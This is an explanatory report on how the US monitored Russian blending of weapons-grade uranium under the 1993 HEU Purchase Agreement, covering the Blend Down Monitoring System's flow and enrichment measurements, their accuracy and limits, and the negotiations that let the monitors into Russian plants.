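The monitor needs to count long enough for the pulse to stand out from random variation in the background. Let S be the count rate from the fragments and B the background rate. In a time t, the detector collects S × t counts from the fragments, while the background varies randomly by about √(B × t). The ratio of the two is

S × t / √(B × t) = S × √(t / B).

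If the measurement needs this ratio to reach some value k, the time required is

t = k² × B / S².

If the fragments give 1 count per second against a background of 100, and k is 10, the monitor needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Halving the background cuts this to 5,000 seconds, but doubling the signal cuts it to 2,500.

The two LEU pipes are harder to measure because they contain less uranium-235. According to March-Leuba and colleagues, the HEU pipe at a typical blending plant holds about 5 grams per meter, the product pipe 0.3 and the blendstock pipe only 0.1. The first two Russian plants, Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk, monitored all three in pipes about 10 cm wide. For the third plant, at Seversk in Siberia, Oak Ridge wanted a stronger signal from the LEU. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (2005), in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation*,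 explain that they could not use more californium because the plant limited radiation to 2 millirem per hour at 1 m from the equipment. The plant instead installed 20 cm pipes for the blendstock and the product, and kept the HEU pipe at about 10 cm.

Doubling the width of a pipe quadruples its cross-section, so each meter holds four times as much gas at the same pressure. If nothing else changed, four times the signal would shorten the counting time by a factor of sixteen. The actual gain also depended on how many neutrons reached the gas in the middle of the wider pipe. A smaller share of the fragments hits the wall in a wider pipe. By the formula that Uckan and Oberer's team used, about 47% of fragments stay in the gas in a 10 cm pipe at 55 Torr, compared with about 70% in a 20 cm pipe.

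Oak Ridge also put eight detectors around each wide pipe and four around each narrow one. Doubling the number of detectors roughly doubles both the signal and the background, which by the formula halves the counting time.

With its lead and plastic shielding, the assembly that holds the californium neutron source weighs 740 kg for a narrow pipe and 950 kg for a wide one. *Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application* describes a later Oak Ridge concept for centrifuge plants that needs no neutron source. It would measure the density of uranium-235 in the header pipes and infer the flow from the inlet pressure and electricity use of the plant's pumps. However, inspectors would need data on the pumps, which some operators might consider more sensitive than a flow reading.

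### The balance at the blending point

Uranium-235 that enters the blending point has to leave through the product pipe, so the readings on the HEU and blendstock pipes should add up to the reading on the product pipe. The enrichments determine the ratio between the flows. Turning one part of 90% HEU into 4% product takes (90 − 4) / (4 − 1.5) = 34.4 parts of 1.5% blendstock. If the monitor on the HEU pipe reads 0.50 grams of uranium-235 per second, the pipe is carrying 0.56 grams of uranium per second at 90% enrichment. Multiplying by 34.4 gives about 19 grams of blendstock per second, which contains 0.29 grams of uranium-235. The monitor on the product pipe should therefore read about 0.79 grams of uranium-235 per second.

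| Pipe | Enrichment | Uranium, g/s | Uranium-235, g/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Blendstock | 1.5% | 19.1 | 0.29 |
| Product | 4% | 19.7 | 0.79 |

HEU makes up less than 3% of the uranium in the product but supplies 64% of its uranium-235. If an operator shut off the HEU and left the blendstock running, the flow of uranium-235 in the product pipe would drop from 0.79 to 0.29 grams per second.

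These expected values are sensitive to the product's enrichment. Product at 4.4%, as in Timbie's yearly quantities, needs only 29.5 parts of blendstock per part of HEU, so the same HEU reading would imply 0.25 grams per second in the blendstock pipe and 0.75 in the product pipe. Deliveries through 1998 are consistent with this higher enrichment. GAO reports that 51 metric tons of HEU had become 1,487 metric tons of LEU, or about 28 parts of blendstock per part of HEU. With 90% HEU and 1.5% blendstock, that ratio gives product at about 4.5%.

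The measured flows of uranium-235 could balance even if no HEU was being blended. An operator could in principle circulate HEU through the monitored pipe in a closed loop and fill the product pipe with ordinary 4% LEU from elsewhere in the plant. If the operator matched the flows, all six readings of enrichment and flow would look right. American monitors could look for such piping when they visited, but they also wanted evidence that the HEU was entering the product pipe.

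### Following HEU into the product

The flow monitor provides that evidence using the fragments it has already created in the HEU pipe. Some of them stay radioactive long enough to pass through the blending point and reach the detectors on the product pipe. The monitor creates the fragments in a recognizable pattern over time so that their radiation can be distinguished from other radiation reaching those detectors.

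*Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba et al., 2005) describes the shutter pattern used at Zelenogorsk. For ten minutes the shutter on the HEU pipe opens and closes every ten seconds as usual, and for the next ten minutes it stays closed. If HEU is flowing into the product pipe, the count there rises for ten minutes and then falls for ten, after a delay while the gas travels to the detector. Pumps and bends mix the gas and would blur a ten-second pulse, but a ten-minute pattern is much harder to erase because even HEU moving at 0.05 m/s travels 30 m in that time.

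The product detectors may be close enough to the HEU shutter for its movement to affect their background. The background would then vary on the same ten-minute cycle, and the software could register a trace even if no HEU had arrived. To prevent this, the software uses only data recorded while all three shutters are closed.

The software sorts these data by minute. It averages the data from minutes 1, 21, 41 and so on, then from minutes 2, 22, 42 and so on, until it has 20 averages that make up one cycle. It then runs two statistical tests. The first checks whether the 20 values vary more than random variation in the counts would explain. The second fits a pattern of ten high and ten low minutes, with the delay free to vary, and checks how much of the variation the pattern accounts for. Each test produces a confidence level, and the software multiplies the two. It also reports the difference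 in counts between the high and low minutes.

In an example from Paducah, the difference was 98 counts with an uncertainty of 13.4, and the combined confidence was 100%. The test loop carried only low-enriched gas, so the test showed that the software could find the pattern, but not that HEU would carry the pattern through a blending point. The first system at Novouralsk then traced HEU into the product.

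At Seversk, the reported tracing values ranged from 65% to 99%. These are confidence levels, not the share of the HEU that reached the product. The software multiplies the confidence levels from two tests, so 65% can come from two results of about 81% each. If the gas carried no pattern, two independent tests would still produce a combined value of 65% or more about 7% of the time, and of 99% or more about once in 20,000 times. The true odds of a false trace are somewhat higher because the software also chooses the delay that fits best. A single reading of 65% is therefore weak evidence, and one of 99% is strong. Uckan and colleagues call the Seversk results very good but give only the range, so it is unclear how many readings were near 65%.

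A trace also can't show that all the HEU was blended. If an operator drew off a third of it between the HEU detector and the blending point, the rest would still carry the pattern. Such a diversion should show up in the balance of the flows if the readings are accurate enough.

### How accurate the flow readings are

The specifications allowed large errors. GAO gives a figure of plus or minus 20% for the equipment in 1999. March-Leuba and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the transparency agreements required 25%, which is also the figure in the specifications for Zelenogorsk and Seversk. Those two specifications allow only 5% for the velocity, so most of the allowance is for the concentration. Measuring the concentration depends on the strength of the source, the loss of fragments to the wall and the efficiency of the detectors, while measuring the velocity requires only a distance and a time.

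The June drop in enrichment at Paducah provided a useful check on changes in flow. Total flow stayed constant while enrichment fell from roughly 1.5% to 1.1%, which implies a 27% drop in the flow of uranium-235. The measured drop was about 30%. But the pressure was higher at Paducah than in Russia, so fewer of the fragments reached the wall. For a 10 cm pipe, the formula gives about 62% remaining in the gas at the lowest pressure tested at Paducah, and about half that at the pressure the engineers expected in Russia. The later revision by Uckan and Oberer's team suggests that the correction for low pressure still contained some error.

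Seversk is a better test because the monitor measured real HEU in a working plant. Oak Ridge and the plant calibrated the system in February 2005, and by July Uckan and colleagues could compare its readings with the plant's own measurements.

| Pipe | Pressure, Torr | Uranium-235 flow the monitor was designed for, g/s | Difference from plant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 44 | 0.27 to 0.54 | 1.5% |
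| Blendstock | 55 | 0.12 to 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Product | 55 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2% |

All three differences are far below 25%. The largest is in the blendstock, which has the least uranium-235 to produce a signal. The HEU result is impressive because the pressure in that pipe was below the recommended 50 to 60 Torr, and according to the formula, only about a third of the fragments would have stayed in the gas.

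With these figures, the balance is a much more sensitive check. In the example above, independent errors of 25% in all three readings could produce a mismatch of about 0.24 grams per second, nearly half the HEU flow, which would let an operator hide a large diversion. With the differences found at Seversk, the mismatch would be at most 0.035 grams per second, or 7% of the HEU flow, even if all the errors added together.

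The comparison covers only the first months after calibration, before the californium had weakened much, and it would not reveal an error shared by the monitor and the plant's instruments. Longer counting doesn't reduce an error in the source strength or the calibration, so if every flow reading is 5% too high, the total tonnage of HEU calculated from those readings is also 5% too high.

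## What the monitors in Russia showed and what they left out

The BDMS kept a continuous record of Russian blending at Novouralsk from February 1999 and at all three blending plants from early 2005. The record consisted of a few numbers about three pipes. American analysts could calculate several more from these, including a rough figure for the gas pressure, but none of these numbers revealed a weapon part or a centrifuge. The United States relied heavily on visits, portable detectors and Russian paperwork to learn where the HEU came from and how much of it Russia had blended.

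### The record

The flow monitor's software at Novouralsk produced new results every minute, according to Uckan and colleagues. For each pipe, it gave the gas velocity, the grams of uranium-235 per meter, and the flow in grams per second with a confidence level. It also gave the two results of the tracing test. The Enrichment Monitor added the percentage of uranium-235 in each pipe. March-Leuba and colleagues list daily averages of that percentage among the output that American monitoring staff routinely received.

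| Information | Did the BDMS provide it? |
|---|---|
| Enrichment in each pipe | Yes |
| Gas velocity, uranium-235 per meter and uranium-235 flow in each pipe | Yes |
| Whether gas from the HEU pipe reached the product pipe | Yes, as a confidence level |
| Times when blending stopped | Yes, from the flow record |
| Gas density and pressure in each pipe | By calculation |
| Total uranium flow in each pipe | By calculation |
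| Other isotopes and chemical impurities | No |
| Conversion of the metal to oxide and then to UF6 | No |
| Shape, mass and number of weapon components | No |
| Number, design and layout of centrifuges | No |

Most of the "No" entries follow from where the instruments were installed. By the time the HEU reached them, Russian workers had cut it into chips, burned the chips to oxide, purified the oxide and converted it to gas. Weapon components went only to the plants at Ozersk and Seversk, so there were none to hide at Novouralsk or Zelenogorsk. Seversk handled every step, but its BDMS was in its own room in the enrichment plant.

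The centrifuges were also upstream of the BDMS. Russia made the blendstock by enriching depleted uranium to 1.5%, and the BDMS measured that gas only on its way to the blending point. A long record of the blendstock flow would show how much 1.5% uranium the plant had used, but not how many centrifuges had made it.

The instruments also did not measure chemical purity. According to GAO, some of the first LEU shipments contained traces of plutonium and other impurities, and in 1996 Russia began purifying the oxide to meet American industry standards. The BDMS did not exist yet, and it could not have detected these impurities anyway because it measured only uranium-235 and the density of the gas.

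### Pressure and throughput

The BDMS did not have to report pressure for the Americans to estimate it. The flow monitor gives the uranium-235 in each meter of pipe, and the Enrichment Monitor gives its share of the uranium. Dividing one by the other, and then by the cross-section of the pipe, gives the density of the uranium in the gas:

uranium density = uranium-235 per meter / (enrichment × cross-section).

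March-Leuba and colleagues list typical conditions for a Russian HEU pipe as about 5 grams per meter, 90% enrichment and a pressure of 0.8 psia, or 41 Torr. In a pipe 10 cm wide, the formula gives 0.71 kilograms of uranium per cubic meter, or about 1.05 kilograms of UF6 once the fluorine is included. At 27 °C, the pressure would be about 56 Torr, roughly a third above the listed value. The listed conditions are approximate, and any error in the flow monitor's concentration reading would carry over into the calculated pressure. Still, anyone who had the displayed results and measured the pipe's width could make this rough estimate without the raw gamma-ray counts.

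Total throughput is even easier to find, by dividing the flow of uranium-235 by the enrichment. The product pipe in the earlier example carries 19.7 grams of uranium per second, or 1.7 metric tons a day. That is slightly more than the roughly 1.5 tons in each cylinder of LEU that Russia shipped.

These inferences probably did Russia little harm. The United States was buying the product, so it knew the throughput from the deliveries. Pressure at a blending point is also weaker evidence about centrifuges than pressure in a cascade header, because a plant can regulate the blending-point pressure separately. Oak Ridge had recommended a regulated pressure of 50 to 60 Torr for the equipment, and in 2005 Uckan and colleagues published the actual pressures at Seversk in an openly available report. If Russia had considered these pressures secret, it would hardly have accepted a system whose designers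 needed to know them in advance.

### How flow fits the 1994 protocol

GAO's 1999 report lists continuous measurement of flow among the rights that Russia granted in October 1996. But GAO also wrote in that report that the United States could monitor "only the concentration of U-235," which seems to rule out a flow monitor.

The protocol was a framework that the two governments filled in with technical annexes they could revise. *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999) dates the formal agreement on the equipment to a December 1996 meeting of the joint review committee. The agreement covered enrichment and flow in all three pipes and the tracing of HEU through the blending point. The two sides revised the annexes on equipment and on Novouralsk that same month, according to GAO's list of annexes.

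So either the protocol had never excluded flow measurements, or the annexes added them. GAO mentions the limit in only one sentence, in a footnote about what counts as weapons-grade uranium, which is too little to settle the question. The first reading is more natural, because GAO states the limit in the present tense nearly three years after Russia had agreed to flow measurements. On that reading, the limit concerned which isotopes the Americans could measure. The flow monitor fits that limit, because its neutrons split uranium-235 and it reports results in grams of uranium-235.

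Limiting which isotopes a monitor can measure protects real secrets. In July 1989, a team of Soviet and American scientists pointed a germanium detector, which can distinguish gamma rays of similar energies, at a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Hafemeister recounts in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that 24 minutes of measurement revealed uranium-235, plutonium-239 and uranium-232. The uranium-232 indicated that the uranium had been in a reactor before the Soviet Union enriched it. An unrestricted detector on the HEU pipe might have revealed similar history.

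### What "nonintrusive" meant

American papers often call the BDMS "nonintrusive", which could suggest that its designers set out to keep plant secrets from the people reading the data. The engineering papers use the word in a plainer sense. According to Mastal and colleagues, the two sides originally wanted a system that workers could mount on the existing pipes without cutting into them. Nothing would touch the gas, so the measurements had to work through the metal, and this is why the system needed radioactive sources. (At Seversk the plant replaced some of its pipes anyway, to get a stronger signal.)

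The equipment was also simple, but for practical reasons. Dan Decman, who managed the program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains in the lab's *A Transparent Success* (2013) that it had to run continuously while the Americans had very limited access to it. The designers therefore chose simple, reliable, modular systems over the newest technology. He does not mention secrecy as a reason.

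A system designed to hide process details would normally have an information barrier, which is hardware or software that takes in a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed result, such as a green light for "above 90%". Hafemeister discusses such barriers for monitoring warheads, where the raw measurements could reveal a weapon's design. Oak Ridge's papers on the three Russian plants describe a computer that displays velocity, concentration and flow, and a cabinet with a keyboard and a printer, but no information barrier.

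The software averages the flow data over several hours, and the Enrichment Monitor's output includes daily averages. This blurs some detail, but both instruments need long counts to reduce random error, so the averaging would have been there even if the plants had had no secrets. Sandia National Laboratories' *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (2010) notes that the lab also designed locked-down housings for the system, but these were tamper-indicating enclosures, which protect the inspecting side from interference with its instruments.

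Russia protected itself by checking what entered and left the plants. Before each of the later two installations, its atomic energy authority spent 30 days inspecting the equipment for security. A Russian commission then had to certify the installed system. Russian staff went to Oak Ridge to learn how the equipment worked, and the training for Zelenogorsk covered a form, called BP-1, for removing data from the blending point (Uckan and colleagues). The two governments had argued over data removal before agreeing on such procedures.

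The program's clearest filter on information was its handling of paper records. American monitors could see plant accounting forms during a visit, but according to Mastal and colleagues, the forms then went to Minatom, the atomic energy ministry, for a classification review. Under an agreement of November 1997, the forms had to reach the US Department of Energy within two months of the visit. If Minatom considered a form commercially proprietary, the form stayed at the plant, and the monitors could only copy the relevant figures by hand.

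The BDMS therefore limited what inspectors could learn mainly because of its location and the rules around it. The sensors also helped by measuring only one isotope, but nobody seems to have added anything to conceal the flow or density of the gas.

### How much of the blending the system covered

Before the BDMS, the best direct evidence about the gas came from samples. At Novouralsk, American monitors could ask for samples from the pipes up to four times a year. From February 1996 to October 1998, Russian technicians took and analyzed 11 samples while the Americans watched, and the plant charged $124,391 for the analyses. This evidence all pointed to weapons-grade HEU, but GAO calls each sample a snapshot. An operator who knew when the next sample was due could have blended HEU that day and other material between samples.

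The first BDMS replaced these samples with a continuous record. A second system followed at Zelenogorsk in early 2003. The third was installed at Seversk in October 2004 and passed its acceptance tests in February 2005. Benton and colleagues wrote that year that, with the third system in place, the program continuously monitored all blending under the agreement.

That was true once all three plants had the equipment, but by then nearly half of the HEU had already been delivered as LEU. *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (Benton, Leich and DiSabatino, 2006) gives a total of 261.7 tons of HEU through December 2005, at a rate of 30 tons a year. About 232 tons must therefore have been delivered as LEU by the end of 2004, which leaves some 268 of the 500 tons for the years when all three plants had the equipment. A large part of the earlier HEU did pass a BDMS, because Novouralsk had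 the equipment from 1999 and had blended over half of the total by 2005, but the 51 tons delivered through 1998 did not.

Other transparency measures did not cover all of those 51 tons either. GAO found that about a third of the LEU delivered from 1995 through 1998, 496 of 1,487 tons, came from plants where the measures were not yet in force. This LEU contained about 17 tons of HEU. It included all of the 1995 deliveries, which came from Novouralsk before the annex for that plant was ready. The State and Energy departments told GAO that they had accepted this deliberately, so that Russia could start shipping the uranium out and receiving money while negotiators worked on the details.

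Benton and colleagues' fact sheet describes the official total of 261.7 tons as HEU that the program had monitored. But that total must include the 17 tons that GAO counted as unmonitored, because 51 tons through 1998 and 30 tons in each of the next seven years already add up to 261.

According to the fact sheet, the installed equipment was available 100% of the time in fiscal year 2005. The target for the following year was 95%, which would have left only about 18 days without readings. Inspectors making six five-day visits a year to Zelenogorsk or Seversk would be there for only 30 days and would rely on the instruments for the other 335.

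The monitors recorded continuously, but *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*, an article from Oak Ridge, explains that inspectors downloaded and analyzed the data periodically. If they did so at Zelenogorsk and Seversk only during the regular visits, roughly two months could pass before anyone noticed a discrepancy. That delay was tolerable for a program meant to confirm twenty years of dilution, but it would matter more if the aim were to stop a state from rushing to build a bomb.

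### What the readings proved about the HEU

The readings resolved the main worry about the deal, which was that Russia would sell ordinary reactor fuel and keep its weapons uranium. Ordinary fuel would have come from the cascades at about 4%, so the monitors would have detected no 90% gas in the HEU pipe and no fission fragments in the product. To fake the readings continuously at three plants, Russia would have needed a supply of 90% gas and hidden pipes to carry it past the instruments and into the product, which would have meant blending HEU anyway.

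Russia could have made fresh HEU to blend down and kept its old stock. The BDMS could not rule this out, because it measured nothing inside the cascades. GAO cites an American estimate that Russia had stopped making HEU for weapons after 1988, but that estimate did not come from the blending points. Cost is a stronger reason to doubt that Russia did this. Mixing 90% uranium with 1.5% blendstock wastes some of the work the centrifuges did to separate the isotopes. By the standard formula, making LEU this way takes nearly a fifth more separation work than enriching straight to 4.4%. Russia would have been losing money on every cylinder to keep old HEU, when it already had far more than it needed.

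The amount of HEU was harder to establish than its presence. The specifications quoted by GAO allowed a 20% error in the flow readings. Novouralsk was due to blend 12 of the 30 tons planned for 1999. If every reading there had been 20% too high all year, the monitors would have recorded about 2.4 tons more HEU than the reported amount. That is enough for about 96 warheads at 25 kg each, the figure the Department of Energy assumed. This is a worst case, because random errors would largely cancel over a year, and the readings at Seversk later agreed with plant data far better than the specifications required.

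The Americans also had a better way to check the amount, because they received the product and could weigh it. Given the enrichment in the three pipes, the mass of LEU determines the mass of HEU that went into it:

HEU = LEU × (e of product − e of blendstock) / (e of HEU − e of blendstock).

At the proportions in Timbie's yearly figures, 12 tons of HEU make 366 tons of LEU, and the formula gives 366 × (4.4 − 1.5) / (90 − 1.5), or 12.0 tons. If the measured enrichment of the product were 1% too high, at 4.44% instead of 4.4%, the result would be about 0.2 tons too high. That is less than a tenth of the 2.4 tons in the flow monitor's worst case.

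This check works only if the LEU in the cylinders came through the blending point and the blendstock stayed at 1.5% throughout. Continuous enrichment readings, flow readings and tracing support both assumptions, even when the flow readings are not very accurate. Benton and colleagues' fact sheet confirms that analysts compared plant operations with the annual rate of LEU deliveries, but it does not give their calculations.

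Until 1999 this comparison was less rigorous than it could have been, because USEC, the American company that bought the LEU, shared its cylinder records with the Department of Energy only on request. After GAO raised the matter, the department asked for monthly reports, and the first arrived in May 1999.

### Detectors, seals and records

The program's other tools covered the steps between the weapon component and the blending point. According to Mastal and colleagues and Lawrence Livermore's account, a monitor present for a whole batch could track it roughly as follows.

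When a sealed container arrives from a dismantlement plant, the monitors check its seals and papers, and a portable gamma-ray detector confirms that it contains HEU. After Russian workers remove the component, a second measurement confirms that the container is empty. The workers cut the component into chips, and the detector measures their enrichment, which should be consistent with the first measurement. The monitors watch the chips go into a sealed glovebox, where they burn to oxide, and the detector measures the oxide. After purification and another measurement, the monitors put American tags and seals on the canisters. At the next plant, they can check that the same canisters have arrived unopened, and measure the HEU again before and after its conversion to gas. From then on, the monitoring is done with the BDMS.

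The program made 2,500 to 3,000 such measurements a year, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's count. Russian technicians operated the detectors because the Americans were not certified to work in the plants, and the equipment stayed under American seals between visits. The seals made it hard for an operator to tamper with a detector, but someone still had to watch every measurement closely.

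The detector measures enrichment but not how many kilograms are in a canister, so the masses came from the plants' own accounting forms. A seal shows that nobody has opened the canister since the monitors closed it, but not that its label was correct. Analysts in the United States looked for missing forms, wrong dates and copying errors, and added their questions to the next team's instructions. They also compared the BDMS readings with the forms and with Russia's declared processing rates. To go unnoticed, a false entry would have had to agree with the instruments, the seals and the cylinders delivered to America.

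The larger weakness was that the American monitors saw only a small share of the batches. By the end of 2005 they had made 184 visits to the four plants. They also had a permanent office at Novouralsk, which they staffed for 80% of the plant's operating time in fiscal year 2005. But Novouralsk only blended the HEU. The weapon components arrived at Ozersk and Seversk, which the monitors visited at most six times a year. Officials told GAO that with this access they could not track the HEU through the whole process.

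In 1997, before the BDMS existed, American monitors relying on paperwork and inspection found that a cylinder of LEU did not meet the agreement's requirements. The State Department refused to accept it that October, and USEC later paid for it under a separate commercial contract. This is the only case in which the checks are known to have found a problem, and outsiders can learn little about it. GAO does not give the exact reason for the refusal, and mentions only an unverified press report that officials doubted the uranium came from warheads.

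### Whether the HEU came from weapons

The BDMS could not show that the HEU had ever been in a warhead, as State Department and Livermore officials told GAO. Uranium enriched to 90% gives the same readings whether it came from a warhead or a storage vault, and Russia had plenty in storage or other uses. GAO cites a US estimate that Russia had 1,270 tons of HEU in total at the end of 1994, not all of which had gone into weapons.

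For keeping weapons-usable uranium away from thieves and other states, blending down 500 tons from a vault works as well as blending down 500 tons from warheads. But the agreement was also supposed to reduce the number of Russian warheads, and for that purpose the uranium's origin is essential, because a country could blend down its spare HEU without dismantling any warheads.

The evidence for weapon origin therefore came almost entirely from the sealed containers, their papers and the detector readings at the start of the process. The Americans had no access to the plants that took warheads apart. They also could not see the bare components, whose shapes were classified, and in 1999 they were still negotiating for a way to watch the cutting. A container that gives off the expected gamma rays and arrives from the expected place probably holds a weapon component, but somebody could have put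 another piece of HEU in it instead.

Published sources differ in how confidently they say the HEU came from weapons. Hafemeister acknowledges that the United States did not monitor the whole chain from warhead to blending plant, but writes that spot checks had given confidence in the weapon origin. GAO's public report, which he cites, is more cautious. It confirms that the uranium was "weapons-grade" but refers readers to a classified version for officials' confidence that it came from weapons. In 2013, Lawrence Livermore wrote without qualification that the program had assured both governments that the HEU came from dismantled weapons. Livermore helped run the program, and its article adds no new evidence of the uranium's origin, so GAO's narrower wording is safer to rely on.

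The program's designers accepted from the start that it would leave such gaps. *Overview of Russian HEU transparency issues*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory paper from the year of the agreement, contrasts the program with earlier arms control regimes, which rested on "a presumption of detecting transgressions as opposed to confirming compliance". In Hafemeister's terms, the program used transparency measures, which give confidence that a state is keeping its word. Verification would have required monitoring intrusive enough to make compliance highly likely even if the state wanted to cheat. The BDMS went further than transparency required, since its evidence from the blending point was close to verification. The evidence about the warheads did not go beyond transparency.

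### The final count

When the final shipment arrived in December 2013, the White House (2013) announced that the two countries had fulfilled the agreement and that the fuel had supplied nearly 10% of American electricity over the previous fifteen years. It described the LEU as "blended down from 20,000 Russian nuclear warheads".

The figure of 20,000 warheads was calculated from 500 tons of HEU at 25 kg per warhead, not counted. The Department of Energy used the same rate in 1999, when it equated 51 tons with about 2,040 warheads. Real warheads contain different amounts of HEU, and the monitors could not measure how much was in any of them.

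## How Russia came to accept the monitors

Russia agreed to monitoring in general terms in February 1993, but six years passed before the first BDMS was running at Novouralsk, and twelve before all three blending plants had a working system. Over that time, the two governments had to negotiate what the Americans could see, whose safety rules applied, who would pay and who could take data out of the building. An advance payment helped persuade Russia to promise in 1996 to accept the equipment, which it then did slowly, on its own terms and one plant at a time.

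### The agreement, the protocol and the annexes

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 1991 that the United States buy diluted Soviet weapons uranium. He suggested that Russian plants do the blending, which would keep nuclear workers there employed. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* (Pavlov and Rybachenkov, 2013) says Moscow also liked this arrangement because the isotopic composition of Russian HEU was classified, so Russia would not let Americans blend the material in the United States. Pavlov was an official of the atomic energy ministry until 1993, and Rybachenkov was a Foreign Ministry counselor on disarmament.

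The decision to blend the HEU in Russia made the monitors necessary. The American proposal of summer 1992 had left open which country would do the blending, according to Timbie. If the HEU had gone to the United States, American laboratories could have weighed and analyzed it. Because it stayed in Russia, the Americans needed people and instruments inside Russian plants.

Negotiators initialed a draft in August 1992. General William Burns and Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, signed the final version the following February. It was six pages long and left the monitoring for later. A memorandum on transparency followed in September 1993, and a protocol signed in March 1994 set up a joint Transparency Review Committee. Between 1995 and 1998, the two sides signed 16 technical annexes to the protocol. Some covered administrative matters, such as notice of visits, tags and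 seals, and laboratory methods. Others set out what monitors could do at each plant.

*HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, explains that the governments designed the agreement to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties. That made the agreement easy to sign, but American monitors had few rights at a plant until negotiators agreed on an annex for it. Negotiators initialed the annex for Novouralsk in November 1995, and monitors first visited the plant in February 1996.

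This flexible approach also let the Americans ask for more as they learned how the plants worked. On visits to Seversk in April 1996, monitors could enter the laboratory, the packing area and the area where workers burned the metal chips to oxide. They left with a better idea of what they were missing. According to Mastal and colleagues, a committee met that December and added access to the store of weapon components and the use of portable detectors, and these rights were fully in effect by February 1997.

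### The $100 million advance

In October 1996, Minatom accepted a list of stronger measures that included the BDMS for continuous monitoring at the blending points. The list also included portable detectors, access to stored weapon components and to the purification of the oxide, and the right to watch workers cut the components into chips. In December, Minatom received $100 million from USEC, the American buyer, which the US government still owned.

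The $100 million was an advance on future deliveries, so Minatom gained earlier use of money it would have earned anyway by shipping LEU. At 10% interest, receiving $100 million a year early is worth about $10 million, though this probably understates the value to a ministry short of cash. According to a December 2000 GAO report, USEC paid $182 million for all of the 1996 deliveries, so the advance was equal to more than half a year's income from the deal.

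The sales contract also improved in November 1996, when USEC and Tenex, Minatom's export company, settled prices and quantities for the next five years. The amount of HEU to be blended would rise from 12 tons in 1996 to 30 tons in 1999. GAO links only the advance to the new monitoring measures, but Minatom had a stake in both the sales and the monitoring negotiations because it ran the plants, negotiated the monitors' access and controlled Tenex.

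Because USEC had paid in advance, it had no payment left to withhold if Russia was slow. In February 1998, the US Department of Energy reported that Russia had carried out 95% of the measures linked to the payment. The BDMS was still almost a year from installation, and the monitors could not yet watch the cutting. Either these two measures fell within the remaining 5%, or the department counted them as partly done, so the percentage was a poor guide to how much monitoring the United States had obtained.

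### Russia's rights at American plants

Russia received monitoring rights of its own. It wanted to know that the United States was turning the LEU into power reactor fuel and not enriching it further for weapons. Its monitors could visit the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, which received the LEU, and the five American plants that made fuel from it.

The concern made technical sense, since LEU is a much better starting point for weapons uranium than natural uranium. But the risk was small in practice, because the United States no longer needed new HEU for weapons, and managers at Portsmouth told GAO that federal licensing rules barred them from making HEU from the Russian material.

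Russia used these rights sparingly. Minatom officials visited American plants seven times from 1996 through 1998, while American monitors made 50 visits to Russian plants between February 1996 and March 1999 and also had a permanent office at Novouralsk. But the two countries revised both sets of rights together, changing the annexes for Novouralsk, Portsmouth and the American fuel plants on December 20, 1996.

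### Approval at Novouralsk

The December 1996 agreement required the equipment to meet all Russian regulations, and the United States had to pay for the approvals. *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities* (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000), which three members of the Novouralsk plant's staff co-wrote, describes the approval process.

In June 1997, Gosatomnadzor, Russia's nuclear safety regulator, issued a stricter rule on foreign equipment in nuclear facilities. Anyone who wanted to install such equipment now had to have specialists assess its safety and its effect on the plant, and then get an independent review of that assessment. The changes to the plant's piping needed a separate certificate.

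The plant hired SNIIP, a state center for testing measuring equipment, to prepare the documents. The Americans supplied certified engineering drawings, manuals and evidence of radiation safety. SNIIP first listed the requirements for the equipment, which Minatom and the plant approved in May 1998. It then assessed the BDMS against those requirements in a second document, approved that November. Another Russian institute reviewed both documents, and the file went to Gosatomnadzor, which gave its final approval in November or December. The two papers by Mastal's teams give different months.

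Meanwhile, the Americans showed the equipment to a Russian delegation at Paducah in June 1998, according to March-Leuba and colleagues. The certification paper dates the visit to June 1997, but that must be a mistake, because Paducah had no working system then. *Design considerations for instrumentation to monitor the enrichment of gaseous UF6* confirms that the enrichment monitor ran there from April to July 1998. Mastal's 1999 paper also dates the installation to April 1998, though a misprint puts the delegation's visit in "June 1988". The certification paper's date may have come from the Russian rule on foreign equipment, which was issued in June 1997.

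The correct date changes the order of events. The Russians approved the requirements in May 1998, then saw the equipment running at the demonstration before SNIIP finished judging whether it complied.

The delegation included people from Minatom, the Novouralsk plant, Gosatomnadzor and VNIITF, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design institutes. They studied the theory and design of the instruments, and plant staff practiced installing them. During the visit, the two sides also discussed certification and arranged to stay in frequent contact.

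The demonstration also saved time. Before it started, the Paducah plant's safety committee had certified the equipment under American nuclear regulations. Russian rules would normally have required further acceptance tests, but the Russian side accepted the American approval instead. Without that approval, the installation might have been delayed well beyond January 1999.

Gosatomnadzor also insisted on an acceptance committee, with members from Minatom, the plant, the regulator itself and the United States. Installation began on January 11, 1999. The committee inspected the equipment before anyone put in the radioactive sources or let gas into the pipes. It then watched the calibration while plant staff measured radiation levels. After checking these measurements, the monitor's data and the plant's operating records, it concluded that the BDMS was fit for continuous operation and did not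 disturb production. The committee signed its letter of acceptance on February 2, 1999.

Timbie writes that Russia supplied the radioactive sources, which both the Enrichment Monitor and the flow monitor needed to work. Russia therefore kept control of an essential component, and the Americans had another reason to check the strength of each new source themselves.

### The dispute over the data

The committee's letter settled whether the BDMS was safe to run, but not how the United States could use its readings. GAO found that the installation at Novouralsk was two years late, partly because of Russian licensing requirements and Russian concerns about how the Americans would use the data. The rule on foreign equipment, issued six months after the December 1996 agreement, must have caused some of the delay.

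In February 1999, the two sides still disagreed over removing and using the data. According to a cable from the US Embassy in Moscow, they also had not settled what to do if the readings did not match the plant's own accounting documents.

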